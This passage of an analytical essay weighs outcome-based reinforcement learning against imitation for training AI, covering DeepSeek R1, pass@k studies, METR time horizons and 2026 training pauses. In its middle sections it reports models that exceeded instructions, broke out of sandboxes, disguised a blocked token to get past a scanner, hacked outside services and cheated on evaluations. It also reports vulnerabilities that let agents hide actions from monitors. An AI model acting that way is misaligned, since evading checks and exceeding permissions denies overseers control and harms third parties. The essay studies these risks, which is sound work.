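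The basic argument is persuasive for a single accurate copy of a person, but weaker for a million fast copies working together, since they could do things no individual has ever been able to do. It also doesn't cover generating many attempts with a copying model and keeping the highest-scoring one.

Cohen and Hutter conclude that regulators will have to limit the spread of agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible. They don't want regulators to stall that effort by bundling it with burdensome rules for safer algorithms.

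Christiano agreed that it would be safest not to build powerful AI for a very long time. But he thought this would be "wildly uncompetitive" and would need strong global coordination. He preferred process-based rewards, which ignore an action's actual consequences, partly because countries and companies would have to give up less.

Cohen answered that rich countries already give up a lot of growth by restricting immigration and housing, without any international agreement to do so. Very few countries have nuclear weapons, and the United States, the European Union and China can strongly influence what other countries do. He also doubted that a government already enjoying 25% growth from imitation learners would risk a great-power conflict to get more. He argued that if an AI system had a 1% chance of killing everyone, it would be rational for China to ban it whatever the United States did.

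One commenter replied that the comparison understates the temptation. Open borders might roughly double world output once, over several decades, while advanced AI might multiply an economy's capacity by 10 to 10,000 within one decade. At 1,000 times, a country that now produces 1% of the world's output would produce ten times today's world total. A single country that went ahead could then undo everyone else's restraint.

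Christiano accepted that limiting AI might not be much harder than limiting nuclear weapons. He still thought it fair to say that this would take strong global coordination, and said the world would probably have to do somewhat better than it had with nuclear weapons.

Christiano also doubted that a ban on reinforcement learning would cover the right methods, because expert iteration could produce much of the same reward hacking, as could a model that plans its actions to get high scores from another model. A regulator would have to monitor every use of AI, not only training runs. He thought a limit on model size would be far easier to enforce. Cohen disagreed about which to prioritize, because he thought changing the objective was more likely to cause problems than making imitation models larger.

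Neither of them disputed that advanced reinforcement learning would be extremely productive. They disagreed about whether governments would forgo it, so both positions are compatible with the premise that developers will use it if nobody stops them.

### What developers trained

OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in writing, and that performance kept improving with more of this training. In February 2025, it released deep research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports. OpenAI had trained the agent end to end with reinforcement learning on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks. Three months later, it released Codex, a programming agent.

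OpenAI trained Codex by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to write code that passes its tests and also follows instructions and resembles what human programmers write. Cotra's recipe includes a similar mixture of rewards for software tasks.

Training agents this way requires *environments*. An environment is software in which the model can act, such as a copy of an online shop or a code repository, together with a set of tasks and a way to score them. By 2025, start-ups were building environments to sell to AI developers. In September of that year, the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

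At $100 an hour, $1 billion would pay for 10 million hours of human demonstrations, or about 5,000 years of full-time work. A recorded demonstration is one example, while an environment can score as many attempts as the developer can afford to run, including attempts by later models. This may explain why a developer would spend so much on environments. Developers can also use environments to test models and to generate attempts for models to imitate, so not all of this spending is on outcome rewards.

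Developers still feature reinforcement learning prominently in their announcements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement for its flagship model, credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Such announcements are good evidence that developers use reinforcement learning, but they don't show how much of the reward came from results, or compare the model with the best one the company could have built for the same money by imitation or step ratings. They therefore support the prediction about what developers would do more clearly than the explanation for it.

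Anthropic's reversal of a safety promise is more direct evidence that competition affects how willing companies are to stop. The company had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it rolled back this promise in February 2026 and, in explaining the decision, considered what would happen if one developer paused to implement safety measures. This concerns the pace of training, not the choice of reward, but it is the kind of reasoning Cotra expected.

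### Pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI did stop several times in 2026. The first time, it stopped using a model it had already trained. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this internal model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a security restriction, but this one often kept trying.

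In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the messaging service Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on the public website GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the software that restricts what it can reach) and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran.

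OpenAI suspended internal access and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long attempts, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. Then it restored limited access. The persistence that caused the failures also made the model useful for hard problems, so OpenAI had a strong reason to keep that persistence and look for ways to control it.

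The next pause did affect training. Fortune (2026) reported that in July OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI halted some of its frontier training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring and strengthened its alignment training. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls, but OpenAI held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra. On 28 August, it restarted the large run it had paused.

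OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to secured environments in August, and OpenAI was moving its safety and alignment work first. Axios said this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber concerns. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks that summer.

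### The September pause and what followed

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported the decision on 26 September. The decision became public hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

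It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI said it had restarted "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference", according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these problems and found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

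On 22 October, outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research also described several vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

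These pauses count against the most literal version of Cotra's racing assumption, in which companies push ahead without stopping. They were also fairly short. If a developer produces a new generation of models every six months, 11 days is about 6% of that time. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since it has had to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. A company that loses control of its agents may lose customers and face lawsuits, so competition can favour a short pause.

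A longer or more general slowdown would require other companies and governments to join. Condon notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for one, and that President Trump had agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers. But Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and an agreement to share information falls far short of the coordination Christiano thought necessary.

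After both training pauses, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning with tighter security rather than changing its method, for instance by training its next model by imitation or removing the rewards for results. On this evidence, safety incidents can delay outcome-based training and make it more expensive, but they haven't made OpenAI give it up.

The new security could still affect which outcomes developers can reward. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and evaluating its frontier models. An offline environment can contain copied websites and simulated customers, but a model inside it can't sell to a real customer or email a real laboratory. A developer that trains only in such environments can't directly reward the real profits and experiments in Cotra's recipe. It has to simulate them, or collect results from models already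 in use and train on the records later.

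## What reasoning models and agents have shown since 2024

Reasoning models and agents make it possible to check the premises of the 2022 argument against real training runs. The most detailed public account of such training comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and described how it was trained in *Nature* that September.

### Training on final answers alone

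*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, both built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, while R1 also had stages of imitation.

DeepSeek used a kind of policy gradient called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes 16 answers to each question, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the others in the group:

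Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is about +3.87. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO doesn't need a value function. DeepSeek considered value functions hard to train because they have to predict the final result from a partly written answer.

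A program calculated R1-Zero's reward from fixed rules. For maths, it compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming contests, it ran the code on test cases. It also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. No part of the reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. A researcher quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* considers maths and code much better suited to this kind of training than people's reading preferences, which are subjective.

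Over 10,400 training updates, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. With majority voting, it reached 86.7%.

R1-Zero did much better than the average contestant, but so do the best contestants. On the 2025 AIME, held after R1's training, R1 solved 11.3 of the 15 problems, and people averaged 6.2. DeepSeek compares R1 with the top high-school students in the United States, which is far below the level of mathematics that no person can do.

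R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek hadn't shown it examples of this, but the pretraining data probably contained some. DeepSeek says V3-Base was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero might therefore have been using reasoning it had indirectly copied from those models.

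To test whether the gains depended on text from earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek repeated the R1-Zero experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the version its developer had prepared for ordinary use. On the 2025 problems, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. Reinforcement can therefore produce large gains without any text from earlier reasoning models, although these scores are far below R1-Zero's.

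### DeepSeek's reasons for skipping human reasoning

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that models trained to replicate human thinking are "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars", which is almost the same as premise 1. They add that people's written solutions often leave out reflection and checking. This resembles Yudkowsky's point about what words omit.

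This hypothesis guided the design, but R1-Zero's success doesn't prove it. A direct test would apply the same reinforcement to two copies of V3-Base after training one of them on excellent human reasoning.

R1 provides a rough comparison. It first learned to copy a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style, which brought it to 59.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement raised this to 74.0%. Another round of copying, on a mixture of reasoning and general writing, raised it to 78.1%, and a final round of reinforcement brought it to 79.8%. R1 slightly outperformed R1-Zero on this test despite the imitation stages. It was also much better at following instructions, but it did worse than R1-Zero on a Chinese maths olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on graduate-level science questions.

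DeepSeek concluded that it needed both methods. Through reinforcement, its model developed ways of reasoning that human examples didn't supply, while imitation worked better for tasks such as creative writing, where a program can't check the answer. DeepSeek used a reward model trained on preferences only for the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because training with it for longer led to reward hacking.

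The results also depended on the starting model. In DeepSeek's early attempts, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters failed to improve meaningfully on the AIME, and their answers grew longer but became repetitive. Larger models improved substantially with the same approach.

### What didn't work for DeepSeek

DeepSeek also tried two of the proposed substitutes for outcome rewards. One was step rewards, which it found useful for choosing among finished answers but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check. Models didn't always label them well enough, and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. The policy also learned to exploit any model that scored its steps.

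The other substitute was tree search, in which a value model scored partly written answers. DeepSeek trained the system on the solutions the search found. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, so DeepSeek limited how many the search could explore from each point. With that limit, the search tended to get stuck on answers that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. DeepSeek also couldn't train a value model accurate enough to produce the continued improvement seen in AlphaGo.

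DeepSeek says these failures don't show that the methods can't work, and its later success with graded proofs supports that caution. But in 2025 it found checking final answers simpler and more effective.

Long tasks were also a problem for reinforcement, DeepSeek's preferred method. DeepSeek did little reinforcement on software engineering tasks because they took so long to evaluate. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software repairs, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base. On the AIME, a mathematics exam whose answers can be checked almost instantly, R1 scored 79.8% and V3 scored 39.2%.

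### Measuring what a model can do in many attempts

R1-Zero may have improved because reinforcement taught it to solve problems that were beyond the base model, or because reinforcement made it reliable at problems the base model could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these explanations using *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct.

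If a model solves a problem with probability p, it has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it at least once in k attempts. In practice, researchers draw a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 of 16 answers are right, for example, the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 45%.

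On a test with ten problems, a base model might have a 10% chance of solving each of seven problems and be unable to solve the other three. After reinforcement, it might have a 70% chance of solving each of six of those seven but no longer be able to solve the seventh.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 42% |
| 10 | 46% | 60% |
| 20 | 61% | 60% |
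| 256 | 70% | 60% |

The trained model is six times as good with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 19 attempts. Someone with a perfect verifier and a lot of computing power might therefore prefer the base model.

### Do base models already have the ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. On maths, code and questions about images, they compared base models with versions trained by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the base models usually overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds.

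In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 maths problems. Its pass@1 on those problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On new problems from the same collection, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Most of the pass@1 gain on new problems came in the first 150 updates. Over the next 300, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 points on the new ones.

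Yue and colleagues also compared which AIME problems the models could solve at all. A base model solved 23 of the 30, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23. They conclude that the training made good answers more common without introducing new kinds of reasoning.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On the AIME, the base model had at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge clearly. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

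The analysis of whether the base model already contained the trained model's reasoning is less convincing, because it used only two problems with 16 answers from each model. The results also had exceptions. Several training methods slightly raised pass@256 on an easier maths test, and one trained model solved a programming problem that its starting model had missed.

The training run was also fairly small. The Qwen2.5-7B experiment used about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's 5.3 million. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would eventually make a model surpass its base model, and thought better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might help.

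### Longer training and later replies

Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia tested longer training in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 updates on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The model was penalised for moving away from a reference copy of itself, so they periodically reset that copy to let the model keep changing.

In *ProRL*, the trained model solved problems on some tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts it made. The biggest improvements came where the starting model was weak. On some maths tests where it was already strong, long training either didn't help or made the results worse when the models had many attempts at each problem. The starting model had already learned to copy R1's reasoning, so *ProRL* doesn't show what reinforcement can add to a model trained only on human text.

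*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a fall in total pass@256 can hide real learning. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, but other problems stopped being solvable as training continued, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. When training used only the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

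However, a model can fail 256 times on a problem it is able to solve. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256. The base model may therefore have already been able to solve some of the newly solved problems, but very rarely. This is still an important improvement for anyone who can't make thousands of attempts.

Problems that the model always fails are a further obstacle, because the model learns nothing under GRPO from a group of 16 wrong answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason ordinary RLVR tends to stay within the base model's range. It proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, to take a model beyond that range.

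*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines how training can leave a model unable to solve problems it could solve before. If a base model solves a problem only occasionally, search with a verifier can find one of its correct solutions, but reinforcement may eliminate those solutions even as average scores improve. The paper's proposed training method does better mainly because it preserves the model's ability to solve such problems. The paper recommends that developers report which problems a model can no longer solve, as well as its final score.

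Evidence from inside the networks also suggests that the changes from reinforcement learning can be modest. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training improved behaviour by changing the distribution of outputs, but left the network's internal representations of arithmetic errors largely as they were. This finding concerns only arithmetic errors, so it doesn't rule out deeper changes in other skills.

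A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that both sides may be right about different problems. Reinforcement makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond its ability. That fits most of these results, including *ProRL*'s, though it is hard to say which problems count as "just beyond" until the training has worked or failed.

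### Why reliability can be enough

The dispute matters less for long tasks than it appears to. Suppose a base model gets each step of a 100-step task right 90% of the time and can't correct its mistakes. Its pass@256 on a single step is essentially 100%, so it seems to have every ability the task needs. But it completes the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts, so its pass@256 on the whole task is about 0.7%.

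Now suppose reinforcement raises the model's accuracy to 99% per step. It then completes the whole task 37% of the time in one attempt, and almost certainly at least once in 256. Its pass@256 on single steps hasn't changed, so reinforcement has added an ability if we measure whole tasks, but not if we measure single steps.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that when a model gets better at reasoning steps it can already perform, it can chain them into solutions that it could not find in practice before. Training on problems the model can solve then prepares it for longer ones that it can't yet solve.

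Reliability can therefore produce superhuman performance on a long task if people know how to do every step but rarely complete them all without a serious mistake. It won't help if one of the steps requires an idea the model never generates.

### Learning from another model's solutions

Imitation also did very well in DeepSeek's experiments when smaller models copied R1. DeepSeek trained these models on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without any reinforcement. One of them, based on Qwen2.5-32B, solved 72.6% of the 2024 AIME problems. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by reinforcement for more than 10,000 updates, it solved 47.0%. The model trained to copy R1 also scored higher on every other reported test, including science questions (62.1% against 55.0%) and programming (57.2% against 40.2%).

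Yue and colleagues also found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Imitating R1 seems to have given the model new ways of reasoning, whereas reinforcement mostly changed how likely models were to use the ones they already had.

Later work needed far fewer examples. *s1* (2025) selected 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000. Training on worked solutions to those 1,000 questions raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on the 2024 AIME from about 27% to 50%. DeepSeek had reached about the same score by using reinforcement learning on a closely related model. *LIMO* (2025) argues that a model with enough knowledge from pretraining needs only a small number of good examples to learn to use that knowledge for complex reasoning.

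The thousand solutions in *s1* came from one of Google's Gemini reasoning models. If people had written them, this would be strong evidence against the need for outcome rewards. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), *LIMO* used R1, a model trained to imitate R1, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B to generate solutions to 2,125 problems. It kept the highest-scoring solution to each problem, ranked those solutions, and trained on the top 800.

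These experiments show that imitation can spread an ability with little compute once some model has it, but not that imitating people would have produced the ability in the first place. None of the six models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 matched it on the AIME, which is what we would expect from premise 1 if R1 takes the place of the human expert. DeepSeek thought that going beyond human intelligence might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

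The small number of examples also suggests that the base model already had most of the necessary knowledge. A thousand solutions can teach a model to work for longer and check its answers, but they can't teach it much mathematics. Reinforcement can also work with relatively few problems. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* describes an experiment in which training on 1,389 carefully chosen problems worked at least as well as training on the full set of 8,523.

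A better test of premise 1 would use a thousand examples written by people who recorded all their reasoning, including mistakes and corrections. These would be expensive, but much less so than recording a thousand month-long projects. Even if they worked well for contest problems, which take hours at most, we wouldn't know whether a similar number would be enough for a research project.

### How long a task can agents complete?

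METR measures progress on longer tasks by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, most of which involve software, and then having AI agents attempt the same ones. It fits a curve that relates an agent's success rate to the time people needed. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts that it will succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent itself may take much less time.

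In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. In May, it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons longer than that.

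In the January figures, horizons doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The faster growth roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, as we would expect if outcome rewards help with long tasks. But developers also improved pretraining, spent more on computing and built better software for agents in those years, so the timing alone is weak evidence.

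METR's June 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are much harder to interpret. The estimate is 11.3 hours if METR counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

A simple example shows how scoring can make such a large difference. Suppose a model's odds of success fall by a third each time the length of the task doubles. If it succeeds on 45% of 16-hour tasks, its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is about 11 hours. If counting successful cheating as success raises that 45% to 84%, the horizon rises to about 270 hours. Most of this higher estimate is extrapolation, because it is far beyond the longest tasks that METR can measure well.

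A customer who wants working software should use the stricter scoring, because a program that passes its tests through cheating may be useless. The higher figure still matters for safety because it suggests that the model could often get a passing score on long tasks without doing the work, which is what Cotra expected outcome training to encourage. But models can also learn to cheat without outcome training, and the range of estimates doesn't show how this one learned.

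Many jobs also demand more reliability than the 50% standard, and most of METR's tasks have results that a program can check. Horizons may be considerably shorter for work such as managing people, where developers have fewer checkable results to reward in training and METR has fewer to score.

### New results in mathematics

Open mathematical problems are a better test of whether AI can do what no person has done. AlphaEvolve improved some known results, and the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Then, in October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model.

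Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, the manuscripts include a new result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

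A formally checked solution to a problem that experts had tried and failed to solve would be superhuman in the strict sense. But many problems are open because few people have worked on them, and a good mathematician might solve some of those in a month. Producing hundreds of correct papers on such problems would be superhuman in speed and breadth, even if no single paper contained an idea beyond human ability, so mathematicians will have to judge each result separately. They will also have to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, because a Lean proof shows only that the formal statement is true.

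Mathematics is also where we would expect outcome rewards to work best, because a proof checker is a nearly perfect verifier and a failed proof does no harm. DeepSeek predicted that machines would surpass people at tasks a verifier can evaluate well, however hard people find them, but expected more difficulty where a reliable reward is hard to build.

### What developers haven't published

We can't tell from the results of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google how much of their models' ability came from outcome rewards. Researchers usually answer such a question with an *ablation*, in which they train the same system again with one part removed. A developer could take copies of one base model, spend the same amount of money improving each with either reinforcement, more human demonstrations, step ratings or search, and then compare them on long tasks. The developers of the strongest closed models haven't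 published such a comparison. Their new models usually differ from the old ones in size, data, reinforcement and computing per answer at the same time.

Open models allow better comparisons. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model but scored 39.2% and 79.8% on the AIME. They differ in more than their rewards, though, since R1 was trained to write long chains of reasoning and therefore uses more computing per problem. Extra computing can't easily replace the training, but some methods come closer than others. Voting among 64 answers to each problem, a crude method, raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Karan and Du's method of sampling from base models got much closer to the results of reinforcement.

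Base models have also become harder to use as examples of pure imitation. If web pages already contained many answers from OpenAI's models when DeepSeek trained V3-Base, later collections of text probably contain a lot of reasoning by models trained on outcomes. A base model that learns from this text is partly imitating models trained with reinforcement, so a strong result from it, even without further reinforcement, wouldn't show that imitating people was enough.

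### The "Era of Experience" and its critics

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton draw a much stronger conclusion from the progress of reasoning models. They predict that agents will soon learn mainly from interacting with the world. These agents would learn continuously over months or years, and their rewards would come from measured consequences, such as a person's heart rate or the strength of a material, instead of an expert's opinion of their plans.

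Silver and Sutton cite DeepMind's AlphaProof, which performed at silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, as an early example of learning from experience. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated around 100 million more through reinforcement learning. They also argue that an agent that reasons only as people do will inherit people's mistaken assumptions, and must interact with the world to correct them.

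AlphaProof supports their case in mathematics, where an agent can gain a lot of experience quickly by running a proof checker. A health agent would have to wait months to learn whether its advice worked, and many other things would affect the result. Longer streams of experience would give it more to learn from but wouldn't remove the delay or make it easier to tell which advice had helped.

Yue and colleagues cite the essay because they think agents that interact repeatedly with an environment might get past the limits they found, but their results also give reason to doubt this. A language model explores by producing text that its pretraining makes likely, and text far from what it learned is usually nonsense that earns no reward. Pretraining therefore makes reinforcement possible but also narrows what the model tries. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because almost any legal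 sequence of moves eventually produces a winner, which isn't true of random actions in a laboratory.

Steven Byrnes, who also criticised process-based supervision, accepts that this kind of learning could become very powerful but objects on safety grounds in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Silver and Sutton suggest that users' feedback could adjust the rewards when an agent behaves badly. Byrnes replies that an agent trained this way would have reason to deceive or manipulate its users, since their satisfaction would be another measurement it could raise by doing so.
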